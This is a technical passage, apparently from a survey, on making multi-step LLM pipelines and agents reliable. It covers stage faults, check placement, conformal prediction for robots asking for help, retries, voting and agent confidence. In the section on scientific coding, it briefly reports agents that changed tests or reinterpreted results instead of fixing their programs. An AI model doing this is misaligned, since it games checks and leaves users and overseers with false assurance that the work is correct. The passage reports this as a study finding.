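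Their pipeline has four stages, which extract the facts, set up the calculation, compute the result and format the answer. In the strict version, each stage after the first sees only the previous stage's output. In the other versions, one, two or all three of the later stages also see the original problem. The researchers ran each version both normally and with a false intermediate result and a wrong answer inserted into the first stage's output. They used four open models with extended reasoning switched off. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

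| Model | One direct call | Strict, no fault | Strict, fault | All stages see the problem, no fault | All stages see the problem, fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 83.3 | 56.7 | 20.8 | 86.7 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.7 | 69.2 | 20.0 | 80.8 | 57.5 |
| Phi-4 | 77.5 | 83.3 | 19.2 | 82.5 | 58.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.7 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 38.3 | 36.7 |

Accuracy after a fault was 23 to 39 points higher when the problem was shown. To test whether longer prompts caused the gain, Bu and colleagues replaced some of the problem's words with blanks. Accuracy generally rose with the share of words left visible, so the gain came from the problem's content.

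Even without a fault, one direct call beat the strict pipeline on three of the four models. On Phi-4 the pipeline scored higher, but the difference could be chance. For the two Qwen models, the pipeline probably did worse mainly because of missing information, since giving every stage the original problem raised the pipeline's score to match the direct call's. In the strict version, later stages can't find a condition that the first stage leaves out. Llama-3.1-8B still scored 13 points below its direct call when every stage had the problem, so splitting the task itself seems to have hurt that model.

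The paper recommends giving the problem to the first stage after the fault and reports that giving it to later stages adds nothing. It bases this on the ratio of accuracy with the fault to accuracy without it. For Qwen3-14B, the ratio rises from 37% to 76% when one stage receives the problem, then falls to 69% when two do. But accuracy with the fault still rises from 53% to 60% when the second stage receives it. The ratio falls only because accuracy without the fault rises more, from 70% to 87%. A designer who cares about right answers should give the problem to at least two stages. The increase in tokens is small, about 60 for restoring the problem to the first stage and another 156 for the other two, in a pipeline that uses 918.

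Passing on all earlier outputs didn't work as a substitute, because those outputs contain the fault. On Phi-4, replacing the faulty message with meaningless filler of the same length raised accuracy by 24 points, even when the problem was included. On Qwen3-14B, the same replacement lowered accuracy by 19 points, perhaps because the faulty message still contained useful facts. A router that deletes a step's output because it is probably faulty may therefore lower accuracy.

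The strict setting is harsher than most real pipelines, and Bu and colleagues note that no widely used framework hides the original task this thoroughly by default. The experiment also used only one kind of fault, in one place, on problems short enough to repeat at every stage. Access to the source helps only if the model can work out the answer from it. In PCFBench, the last stage could see the original images but still did much worse with predicted inputs than with correct ones.

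### Where a check pays

If no later step can repair an error and all steps are equally reliable, a check that makes one step more accurate raises the run's chance of success by the same amount wherever it is placed. An early check also avoids running later steps that would have built on the mistake. A check just before the final action can catch errors from every earlier step, but fixing them may mean redoing most of the run.

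When later steps can sometimes recover, the value of a check depends on how much damage the error would do. The rule for human review, (1 − p)kL > c, then needs one more factor, and L becomes the loss from a failed run. Ignoring false alarms, a check that corrects a share k of the step's errors is worthwhile when

(1 − p)·k·(A₁ − A₀)·L > c,

where A₁ is the run's success rate when this step is right and A₀ is its success rate when the step is wrong. On Phi-4, the fault lowered success by 64 points in the strict pipeline and by 24 points when every stage saw the problem. If the first stage is wrong 5% of the time, the check corrects 80% of its errors and L is 100, the check is worth 2.6 in the strict pipeline and 1.0 in the other. At a cost of 2, it pays only in the strict one. Checks therefore belong after steps that discard information the later steps need, unless the designer can simply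 pass that information on.

An inspector, a model that reviews the pipeline's work, also needs to see the original problem, and a badly placed one can be worse than none. Bu and colleagues compared inspectors that saw the problem with inspectors that didn't. After a fault, accuracy was 36 to 61 points higher with the informed inspector. The uninformed inspector changed no results on the two Qwen models. When there was no fault, it lowered accuracy by 19 points on Phi-4 and 13 on Llama-3.1-8B.

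Timing matters even for mistakes that an agent can undo. In the ALFWorld runs that contained an error, the first error came about a third of the way through for Qwen3.5-9B and a fifth of the way through for Llama-3.1-8B. In about 60% of those runs, the agent got back to where it had been before the error, but only 10% and 8% of the runs succeeded, respectively. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the steps spent on undoing the error, which left too few to finish the task.

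The best place for a check in the refund agent is right after it reads the order number, because the database lookup and the policy check don't receive the email. The check could compare the customer's name and the broken kettle mentioned in the email with the order that the database returns. This would usually catch a misread digit before the agent did any work on the wrong order.

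## A robot planner that asks for help

Conformal prediction sets a threshold on a model's confidence that meets a target error rate on average, even when the confidence is badly calibrated. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses it in a system called KnowNo to decide when a robot should ask a person what to do next. Several later systems build on KnowNo.

Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and the counter has a plastic bowl and a metal one. A language model (PaLM-2L in most of the experiments) writes four possible next actions, and KnowNo adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then picks an option by its letter, and the probability it gives each letter serves as its confidence in that option. KnowNo drops the implausible options. If exactly one is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, the robot asks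 the person to choose.

Scoring single letters avoids the length bias that affects the probabilities of whole sentences. When Ren and colleagues scored whole sentences instead, the robot needed help in every case with a vague number, such as "a few blocks", compared with 79% of those cases when they scored letters.

### From past cases to a threshold

Split conformal prediction starts with a calibration set of past cases with known right answers, kept apart from the model's training data. Each case gets a score of 1 minus the model's confidence in the right action, so a high score means low confidence in that action. For n cases and a tolerated error rate ε, the designer sorts the scores from low to high and takes the one in position (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, as the quantile q. In a new case, the prediction set contains every option with a confidence of at least 1 − q.

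Suppose the designer has nine past cases and tolerates errors in 20% of new ones. The model's confidence in the right action was 0.95, 0.91, 0.88, 0.80, 0.74, 0.62, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.12. Each case's score is one minus that confidence. The cutoff is the eighth-lowest score, since (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8. That score is 0.70, so an option needs a confidence of at least 0.30 to enter the set.

| New case | Confidence in the five options | Options in the set | What the robot does |
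|---|---|---|---|
| One bowl on the counter | 0.90, 0.04, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01 | 1 | Acts |
| Two bowls | 0.52, 0.38, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02 | 2 | Asks |
| Unfamiliar object | 0.40, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15 | 1 | Acts |

If the new case comes from the same source as the nine old ones, its score is equally likely to hold any of the ten ranks. The score therefore has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight, and whenever it is, the set contains the right action. The robot then either takes that action or offers it to the person, who is assumed to choose correctly.

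In the third row, the robot acts on an option with a confidence of only 0.40, because no other option reaches 0.30. Under the cost rule, the robot would ask for help here if a question were a fifth as bad as an error. The 80% guarantee is an average over all cases, so it does not rule out low-confidence actions like this one, or a group of cases in which the robot does badly. For example, if a tenth of instructions are difficult, a robot could cover the right action in 90% of the ordinary ones and only 40% of the difficult ones and still reach 85% overall.

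The average is also taken over possible calibration sets, so a particular set can produce a threshold that misses the target. With only nine cases, there is about a 7% chance that the threshold's true success rate is below 60%. Ren and colleagues used 400 cases and a stricter version of the rule, which makes it 99% likely that the threshold reaches the target. For a target of 85%, the stricter rule requires calibrating to about 89%.

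An unreliable confidence score mainly makes the planner ask for help more often. GPT-3.5 tended to favour the letters D and E whatever the options were, yet in the kitchen tests it still met the 85% target for choosing the right action. It asked for help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for PaLM-2L.

### Calibrating on the worst step

The basic method does not cover a plan with several steps, because the steps depend on one another and each action changes what the robot sees next. Ren and colleagues therefore treat a whole plan as one case and score it by the step where the model had the least confidence in the right action.

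Suppose the lowest confidences in nine past plans were 0.85, 0.78, 0.70, 0.61, 0.52, 0.40, 0.28, 0.15 and 0.06. With the same 20% error rate, the threshold is now 0.15. If the lowest confidence in a plan is at least 0.15, so is the confidence of every other step, and the robot can therefore apply the threshold one step at a time without knowing what comes later. The drawback is that an option rated 0.20, which the single-step threshold would have dropped, can now trigger a question.

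The alternative is to split the 20% error budget evenly across the steps. In a ten-step plan, each step gets 2%, so its set must contain the right action 98% of the time. The plan then succeeds at least 80% of the time, however the steps depend on one another. The success rate is about 82% if the misses are independent, which is close to the target, but 98% if they all fall in the same plans, in which case the robot has asked many questions that the target did not require. Worst-step calibration adjusts to the dependence in the data, which is why Ren and colleagues prefer it.

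Splitting also needs more data. A 2% error rate requires at least 49 calibration cases for each step before the rule gives any threshold, whereas a 20% rate for whole plans requires four. But with separate thresholds, a single difficult step doesn't lower the threshold for all the easy ones.

### How often the robots succeeded and asked

Ren and colleagues tested the multi-step version on a robot arm that sorted three toy foods according to a person's tastes, with only partial information about those tastes and a target success rate of 75%. They tested a single-step version on a mobile robot in an office kitchen, with a target of 85%. The "simple set" in the table adds options in order of confidence until their combined confidence passes a fixed level, which the researchers tuned to match KnowNo's planning success.

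| Test and method | Right plan | Task completed | Steps with a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, no help | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Sorting, simple set | 76% | 72% | 72% |
| Sorting, KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% |
| Kitchen, no help | 62% | 51% | 0% |
| Kitchen, simple set | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |

The plans met their targets, but the kitchen robot completed only 76% of its tasks. The guarantee covers the choice of action and assumes that the robot can carry it out.

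The robots also needed a great deal of help. The sorting arm asked at least one question in 92% of its trials. In the kitchen, the robot asked for help in 67% of cases, which raised the share of correct plans by 25 percentage points, or one extra success for about every 2.7 questions. Asking was worthwhile if a failure was more than 2.7 times as bad as a question. *CoFineLLM* (2025) fine-tunes the planner to produce smaller prediction sets and reports fewer requests for help than earlier methods.

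### When an agent's actions change the data

Conformal prediction assumes exchangeability, which *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) explains as a distribution of examples that does not depend on their order. This assumption holds for independent cases from one unchanging source but not for successive steps of an agent's run.

KnowNo avoids the problem by calibrating on plans that record what the robot sees when every earlier action was right. In use, the robot sees something different only after its first wrong action, and by then the plan already counts as a failure under the guarantee. This argument requires a well-defined right action at each step. If either of two colas would do, the person must pick the one that the model ranked higher, or what the robot sees next will no longer match the calibration plans.

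This is harder for software agents. A coding agent can fix a bug through many different sequences of commands, and, as Lin and colleagues point out, whether a step was correct may depend on how the run ends. *ToolChain-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) instead calibrates on complete runs of agents that search for documents and call tools. It gives each step a risk score S and combines the scores into 1 − (1 − S₁)(1 − S₂)…(1 − Sₙ). This has the same form as the product rule for independent steps, but it doesn't assume independence because the result is only used to rank the runs. The router accepts runs that score below a threshold set from past runs.

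The method is called conformal risk control, which extends conformal prediction from prediction sets to other kinds of loss. For n past runs and a risk limit α, the designer picks the highest threshold for which

(1 + number of accepted runs that failed) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

With 99 past runs and a limit of 8%, the threshold must let through no more than seven failures. The steps in a run can depend on one another in any way, as long as whole runs are exchangeable.

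The 8% is a share of all runs, including those the router rejects. If it accepts only a fifth of them, 40% of the accepted runs could fail without breaking the limit. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) argues that the error rate among accepted answers is more useful, and designs its guarantee around that rate. Opoku and Banahene's guarantee also assumes that interventions are harmless. If the router retries a risky run and then accepts the second attempt, the designer must calibrate on the whole procedure, including the retry.

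Opoku and Banahene tested the method on a small question-answering agent, after making its document search less reliable than it had been during calibration. With an 8% limit, calibrating only on the final answer's score let through failures in 12.2% of runs, compared with 1.0% for their method. Both stopped about 58% of runs. A run counted as a failure if the document did not support the answer, so a score that did not account for the search was bound to miss some failures.

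The paper's theory did not guarantee the good result under changed conditions. For such cases, it adds a margin to the risk limit, based on how far new runs differ from old ones and how many old runs are still relevant. In one test the median margin was 0.675, far too large to certify an 8% limit, although the measured risk was only 0.3%.

*Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) more directly addresses how the threshold affects a run. It studies models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. It tests each threshold on complete tasks, with the robot asking an expert whenever its uncertainty exceeds the threshold. The measured success rate therefore reflects how each request affects the rest of the task.

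Changing the agent can also break exchangeability. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) gives the example of a vehicle near pedestrians. A new driving policy changes how the pedestrians move, so the old calibration data no longer apply, but recalibrating changes the policy again. The paper's method updates the policy in rounds and accounts for the resulting shift in pedestrian behavior between rounds.

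*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) estimates a new policy's risk by reweighting results from the old one. This is possible because an agent can often compute how likely each action is under both policies. Suppose the refund agent settles 90% of cases by a standard route with a 2% error rate and 10% by a fast route with a 20% error rate. Its overall error rate is 3.8%. A new version that used the fast route for 40% of cases would have an error rate of 9.2%.

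If the firm tolerates a 7% error rate, the method limits how much more often the new version may take any action than the old one did. With a cap of twice the old rate, the fast route's share falls from 40% to 20%, while the standard route keeps its 60%. Rescaling these shares to add up to 100% gives 25% and 75%, with an error rate of 6.5%. The real method also corrects for small samples and searches for the largest cap that keeps the error rate within the firm's limit.

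In a test on designing artificial sequences that mimic biological molecules, over 80% of the uncontrolled model's proposals eventually broke the rules. The method kept this rate under control, and moderate limits also improved the best designs, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. But the model had only 14 million parameters. The theory still assumes a stable mix of incoming requests, and the guarantee still holds only on average.

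That average can be dangerous for agents that call tools. Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, note that an email tool may safely take its message text from an untrusted document but should never take the recipient from one. Averaging over many harmless fields can hide errors in a rare but dangerous one, so they calibrate each kind of field separately and pool the rarest kinds. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) likewise calibrates by software project, because one project, Django, supplies 46% of its data. Separate calibration needs enough examples in every group, which means at least 99 for a 1% error rate.

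### How often working agents ask

Most agents in everyday use have no conformal threshold, and the model decides when to ask for help. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, Anthropic analysed about 500,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it asked more often than users interrupted it. This suggests that the agent can recognise difficult tasks to some extent, though Anthropic cautions that it may not stop at the right moments.

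The agent most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). It also stopped to clarify vague requests (13%) and to get passwords or other access (12%). Users most often interrupted to give missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), so the agent had probably failed to ask some useful questions.

*SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of coding sessions that developers chose to publish, reports less favourable results. Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, while users interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2%. Users also corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts. The two studies cover different users, which may explain part of the disagreement. More questions would not have prevented all of the corrections, since some concern plain coding mistakes. Neither study compared the same tasks with and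 without questions, so neither shows how much asking helped.

In *Magentic-UI*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) made such a comparison using simulated users. Magentic-UI is a Microsoft research prototype in which a lead agent proposes a plan, lets the user edit it and then assigns the steps to other agents. The developers instructed the lead agent to treat the user as another member of the team and to ask for help when a task is unclear or the other agents are stuck. They wrote that instruction after trying the system informally, because they had no data on when best to interrupt the user.

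They ran it on 162 tasks from GAIA, the set of assistant tasks, using GPT-4o for the agents.

| User | Tasks solved | Tasks in which the agent asked for help |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3% | 0% |
| Stronger model (o4-mini) | 42.6% | 4.3% |
| GPT-4o with a human-written solution plan | 51.9% | 10% |

The informed user raised success by almost 22 points. The agent asked questions during the work in only 10% of tasks, so those questions can account for at most ten of the points. The user also commented on the initial plan and gave the final answer in the 18% of tasks where the agent produced none, so the gain comes from the user's help throughout the task.

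*LHAW* (2026) counts loss of trust among the harms of asking too many questions, along with delay and demands on the user's attention. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) gives the agent a budget of interruptions and penalizes questions of little value more heavily. For example, asking a shopper for a price already shown on the product page incurs a larger penalty than asking for a size the shopper hasn't stated.

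Mozannar and colleagues also watched 12 people use Magentic-UI for an hour each, with three tasks running at once. Six thought the agent did not need permission to put an item in a shopping basket, though several wanted to approve payments. Five wanted the agent to ask more questions when a task was vague, and two of them preferred to get them all at once.

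## Retrying steps after a check or a vote

Asking a person is slow, so many pipelines check a step automatically and have the model try again if the check finds a fault. A check can also flag good work, and the attempted correction may then spoil it. Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, describes this trade-off with four rates:

- The catch rate c is the share of wrong steps that the check flags.
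- The fix rate r is the share of those flagged errors that the correction repairs.
- The false-alarm rate f is the share of right steps that the check flags.
- The breakage rate b is the share of false alarms in which the correction ruins the right step.

(In this section, b and c no longer stand for the backup's success rate and cost.)

A step can end up right in two ways. It can be right at first, with probability p, and stay right unless the check flags it and the correction breaks it. Or it can be wrong at first, and the check catches the error and the correction repairs it. Adding the two gives the effective reliability of the step:

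p′ = p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)cr.

If the steps are independent, a run of n steps succeeds with probability p′ⁿ. The table uses p = 0.95, c = 0.8 and r = 0.7.

| Check | f | b | Reliability of one step | Success of a ten-step run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 95.0% | 60% |
| Few false alarms | 0.05 | 0.2 | 96.9% | 73% |
| Many false alarms | 0.3 | 0.3 | 89.3% | 32% |

Checking helps only if (1 − p)cr is greater than pfb. This condition gets harder to meet as the model improves, because there are fewer errors to repair and more correct steps to break. At p = 0.99, the check with few false alarms lowers the success rate of a ten-step run from 90% to 87%. A firm that upgrades its model should therefore test whether its old check still helps.

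### What checking added to an enterprise agent

Dastidar measured these rates on Leni, an AI business analyst sold by the company he founded and runs. When Leni edits a spreadsheet, Claude Opus 4.6 writes the formulas but can't see their results. The system recalculates the workbook in LibreOffice and reads the values back. A small model trained for this job compares them with the task. If it flags a discrepancy, Claude corrects it and the small model checks again, for at most two rounds.

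The check ran on 397 tasks from SpreadsheetBench Verified, and 40 of the workbooks had errors. It flagged eight of those 40 (c = 0.20) and none of the 357 correct workbooks. Claude repaired six of the eight (r = 0.75). These rates are for whole tasks, so they don't show how the benefit would compound over steps.

The check was therefore weak but safe. Even if the true false-alarm rate were 1% and every false alarm ruined a workbook, the loss would be 0.9 percentage points, less than the gain of 1.5. Raising the catch rate would help most. Catching the other 32 errors and fixing them at the same rate would add about six points, while repairing the two flagged errors that Claude failed to fix would add half a point.

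Dastidar also compared the full system with its base model on three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Task | Base model | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench Verified | Editing spreadsheets | 80.25% | 91.25% |
| BullshitBench v2 | Rejecting questions with invented premises | 87% | 97% |
| GAIA | Open-ended assistant tasks | about 60% | 75.2% |

Most of the improvement came from scaffolding, the prompts, tools and planning code around the model. On spreadsheets, scaffolding accounted for 9.5 of the 11 points and the check for 1.5. On GAIA, Dastidar estimates that splitting the work between a planner and executors added about ten points, sending each step to a suitable model added four, and checking added one. He could not split the gain on BullshitBench, where the check is the whole method. The system breaks a question into claims and classifies each one before answering.

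The small specialist models seem to matter mainly as checkers. When Claude checked its own spreadsheets instead, the number of repaired tasks fell from six to two. A similar swap on BullshitBench lowered the score by four or five points. Dastidar concludes that the checker should be independent of the model that did the work. But the swap also replaced a model trained for checking with a general one, so either difference could explain the result. The vendor also ran each comparison only once, and a difference of four tasks in 400 could be chance.

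### Voting on a million small steps

A pipeline can also repeat a step several times and compare the answers. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) did this with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. A model that got 99.9% of moves right would typically make its first mistake after about a thousand moves.

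Their system makes one move per call. The model receives the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and it returns the next move and the new position. The system keeps asking until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If a single answer is right with probability p, and all wrong answers are identical (the worst case), the right answer wins with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ),

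provided p is above 0.5 and the attempts are independent. With p = 0.99 and k = 3, the vote goes wrong about once in a million moves, so the whole puzzle succeeds 34% of the time. With k = 4, it succeeds 99% of the time. The next table shows the margin needed for at least a 95% chance of a perfect solution when p = 0.99.

| Disks | Moves | Margin k | Expected calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,023 | 3 | 3,100 |
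| 20 | 1.05 million | 4 | 4.3 million |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 6 | 6.6 billion |

The required margin grows with the logarithm of the number of moves, s, so the total cost grows in proportion to s·ln s. This depends on keeping the steps tiny. At the same accuracy, a call that made 100 moves would get them all right 37% of the time, and a call that made 1,000 would do so about once in 23,000 attempts. A vote among 1,000-move calls would therefore almost never include two correct answers.

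Meyerson and colleagues also discarded any answer longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and asked again. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten, compared with about one in a thousand for shorter ones. Long answers were too rare for discarding them to change the average error rate much. The main benefit was fewer cases where the first two votes on a move were both wrong. Repairing badly formatted answers, as many programs do, left more of these double errors than discarding them.

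The system used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without extended reasoning, and a margin of three. It solved the puzzle without error. One move took 18 rounds, which shows that some steps can be much harder for a model than others that look the same.

The puzzle suits this method unusually well. It is already divided into moves, and the prompt supplied the strategy, so the model didn't have to plan. The answers are short enough for a program to compare exactly. The researchers also knew the right answers, so they could estimate p on a sample of moves and choose k before starting the full run. Because the vote on each move ends before any disk moves, a single wrong answer adds only two calls, one right answer to cancel it and one to replace it.

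In the refund agent, voting would work for reading the order number but not for writing the reply, because two good replies rarely match word for word. Programs have the same problem. *DIANOIA* (2026) reports that voting among five attempts raised the score on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, by only two points. The agent can also vote on whether to pay a refund, but it can't vote on the payment itself, because that would mean paying the refund more than once.

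### When repeated attempts share an error

Voting works when wrong answers differ from one another. Attempts by one model often make the same mistake, which is why retrying with the same model fixed so few errors in the single-query comparison. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), Llama-3-8B solves problems from a mathematics benchmark 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include a right answer 96% of the time. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

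Voting can lower accuracy on such problems. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, a vote among 64 attempts is right only about 3% of the time. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, tested 64-way votes on 198 graduate-level science questions. Voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 57% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 66% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34% to 37% for Qwen and from 27% to 31% for Llama, because the gains on the other questions were larger. These are small, older models, and a stronger model would have fewer questions on which its most common answer is wrong.

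*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared the same Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning made errors rarer, but those that remained were harder to detect from disagreement between attempts. It cut the share of problems on which fewer than half the attempts were right by a factor of 2.7 on average. However, it also raised the chance that two wrong answers matched in all ten comparisons of this kind. On one mathematics benchmark, that chance was 0.49 with reasoning and 0.30 without it for the 32-billion-parameter model.

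A shared source can mislead even agents that otherwise make unrelated mistakes. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni, 2026) calculates the effect for nine agents voting yes or no. If each is wrong 20% of the time independently, the majority is wrong 2% of the time. If in a tenth of cases all nine read the same faulty document, and each is then wrong 90% of the time, the majority is wrong in 12% of all cases and in 24% of cases where the vote is unanimous. Nine agents that are each right 80% of the time seldom all agree, so a unanimous vote is a sign that they may have read the faulty document.

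This changes which votes a router should check. Suppose the router can send 24% of cases to a verifier that is wrong 2% of the time. Checking the closest votes leaves an overall error rate of 10.0%, compared with 9.4% for checking cases at random. Checking the cases with the largest expected gain, starting with unanimous votes, leaves 6.7%. But if the faulty document makes each agent wrong only 80% of the time, checking close votes first is best. A designer needs labelled cases at each vote margin to know which situation applies.

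### Checks that add new evidence

A model checking its own work has the same weakness as a vote, because whatever caused a mistake can also hide it. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) describes an experiment by Tsui in which 14 open models often failed to correct errors in their own output but corrected identical errors presented as someone else's. The average rate of this "blind spot" was 64.5%. *Governance Records as Supervision* (2026) cites work in which self-critique made plans worse and a reliable outside checker improved them.

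A test suite gives the model new evidence, such as the input on which its program fails. But if the agent also writes the tests, they may contain the same misunderstanding as the program. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, studied 249 wrong programs that agents submitted for engineering simulations. In 28.5% of cases, the agent's tests shared an error or an untested assumption with its code. In one case, Kimi K3 misread the meaning of a material property and calculated the tests' expected results from the same misreading. In 12% of cases, the agent changed a test or reinterpreted its result instead of fixing the program. The most common problem, in 73% of cases, was that the tests covered too few situations.

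Hamdi and colleagues then gave the testing to a second agent, which saw the specification and could run the program but couldn't read its code. With GPT-6 Astra writing the code and Claude Fable 5.1 testing it, the estimated chance that three attempts would all succeed was 88.8%, compared with 68.8% for Astra alone and 79.4% for Fable alone. The improvement can't all be credited to the separate tester, because the models working alone had to answer in one go and couldn't run anything.

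Even an independent check limits what retries can achieve. Suppose a router retries a step from scratch until an output passes. The share of passing outputs that are right is

p(1 − f) / [p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 − c)],

and Iyengar proves that further retries can't raise success above this level. With c = 0.8 and f = 0.05, the limit is 99% for a step that the model gets right 95% of the time, 83% at p = 0.5 and 35% at p = 0.1. On a hard step, most of the outputs that pass are wrong. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) describes the same pattern in coding. Easy tasks pass within a few attempts, and the hard ones that remain are more likely to pass wrongly. If wrong code has a cost, further attempts soon do more harm than good. After a few failures, the router should therefore switch models or ask a person.

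Adding more judges raises the limit only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar used the verdicts of eight language models on answers to a set of mathematics problems. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight models, and replacing a single judge call with a majority vote over nine calls to randomly chosen judges barely changed the success rate. On graduate-level science questions, where the judges disagreed more about wrong answers, the same change raised the success rate by up to 4.8 points.

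Rejecting an output is also pointless if nothing better will replace it. A coding agent fixed 32.5% of a set of real software issues with one attempt each. When the system submitted only the attempts that a language model approved, the figure fell to 25.1%, because the model rejected some correct fixes. Strict screening became worthwhile once there were at least four attempts to choose from.

The checker may not need to be a different model. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 write three small web services and tests for them. GPT-5.5 and a second copy of Claude each wrote tests as well, without seeing the first copy's conversation or tests. Of 46 faults planted in reference versions of the services, the original tests caught 85.1% on average. The second Claude's tests caught 95.4%, and GPT-5.5's caught 85.1%. The study used only one model from another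 company, so this may reflect GPT-5.5's ability at the task rather than the value of using a different model.

The second copy's new tests also raised many false alarms. They rejected 14 of the 15 programs Claude had written, all of which were correct. A bug in the software that ran the tests caused six of these rejections, but the other eight would have happened without it. Still, none of the programs ended up wrong. The instructions allowed the first copy of Claude to reject a complaint that contradicted the specification, and in at least one case it correctly blamed the test software and left its program alone. In the formula for step reliability, f was very high but b was zero, so the false alarms added time without reducing accuracy. A retry prompt should therefore include the evidence of the fault and allow the model to keep its original answer.

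## Research agents: confidence before and after the answer

An agent that searches the web for an obscure fact usually has no test suite to check its answer, so a router deciding whether to retry must rely largely on the agent's own confidence. The designer must choose when to read that confidence. An early reading could let the router stop a failing run before most of the work is done. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well confidence predicts failure at each stage.

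The researchers tested five open-weight models, ranging in size from Qwen3.5-27B (27 billion parameters) to Kimi K2.6 (a trillion). The 646 questions came from three sources: BrowseComp, which covers facts that are hard to find online; its Chinese-language counterpart, BrowseComp-zh; and the text-only part of Humanity's Last Exam. Each model attempted every question eight times, with a search engine, a page reader and up to 80 tool calls per attempt. The average run took 32 steps on BrowseComp and 14 on Humanity's Last Exam. The agent stated its confidence from 0 to 100 at every step, and the researchers also recorded its token probabilities.

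### Halfway and at the end

The confidence stated at the last step separated successful runs from failed ones with a mean AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through the run, no signal exceeded 0.60, and at 90% none reached 0.70.

Using the lowest confidence so far, instead of the latest, raised the halfway figure only from 0.60 to 0.62. Statistical models that combined stated confidence with four token-probability measures did no better than stated confidence alone at any stage. Agreement between the eight attempts did better than final confidence on Humanity's Last Exam, but a router can only measure it after running all eight.

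A live router might do even worse, because the halfway point of a run isn't known until the run ends. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, tested a monitor for coding agents and got an AUROC of 0.63 a quarter of the way through each run, but 0.57 at a fixed turn that revealed about as much of the run. A run's final length alone predicts failure with an AUROC of 0.61, and testing at the quarter mark reveals some of that information because the mark's position depends on the final length.

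The agents in the research experiment also looked badly overconfident. Halfway through, their mean confidence was 77%, but only 31% of the runs succeeded. This gap is hard to interpret because, under the main prompt, the agents estimated the chance that their next tool call would return relevant information, which can be high even in a run that is likely to fail. Their mean confidence was still 65% at the end, which is better evidence of overconfidence.

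Li and colleagues also tried two prompts that asked for the chance of reaching the correct answer by continuing on the current path. With one model on the two BrowseComp sets, AUROC again stayed low until near the end, so the wording of the main prompt probably doesn't explain the weak early signal. For routing, Hathidara's training target, the success of the whole run, is a better thing to predict than success on the current path, because an agent can leave that path and still succeed.

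It is also unclear how much of the late improvement comes from new evidence and how much from writing the answer. *DualStake* (2026) describes a way to separate the two by asking a research agent for its confidence after the last retrieval and again after it answers. The agent has the same evidence both times.

### Path switching

Li and colleagues attribute much of the weak early signal to path switching, in which the agent abandons one line of search for another. In one BrowseComp question, the agent had to identify someone who was a headmaster from the 1940s to the 1960s, taught a future Nobel laureate, and became an ambassador in the 1970s.

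| Step | Action | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search for a headmaster who became an ambassador | 70% |
| 2 | Repeat the search in other words | 65% |
| 3 | Switch to headmasters whose student won a Nobel Prize | 60% |
| 4 | Switch to a search combining the school, the laureate and the ambassador | 55% |
| 5 | Read the Wikipedia page on Francis L. Bartels | 85% |
| 6 | Search for Nobel laureates from his school | 90% |
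| 7 | Confirm the answer | 95% |

The agent was least confident about the search that led it to the right man. A router that stopped runs when confidence fell below 60% would have stopped this one at step 4.

A small calculation shows why switching weakens the signal. Let s be the chance that the current path leads to the answer, and w the chance that the agent finds the answer some other way if it doesn't. The run then succeeds with probability

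s + (1 − s)w.

Suppose one run is on a path with s = 0.2 and another is on a path with s = 0.6. If w is 0.5, the runs succeed 60% and 80% of the time, so a 40-point difference between the paths becomes a 20-point difference between the runs. If w is 0.1, the success rates are 28% and 64%, a difference of 36 points. Even a perfect estimate of s therefore predicts the outcome less well when the agent is good at starting again.

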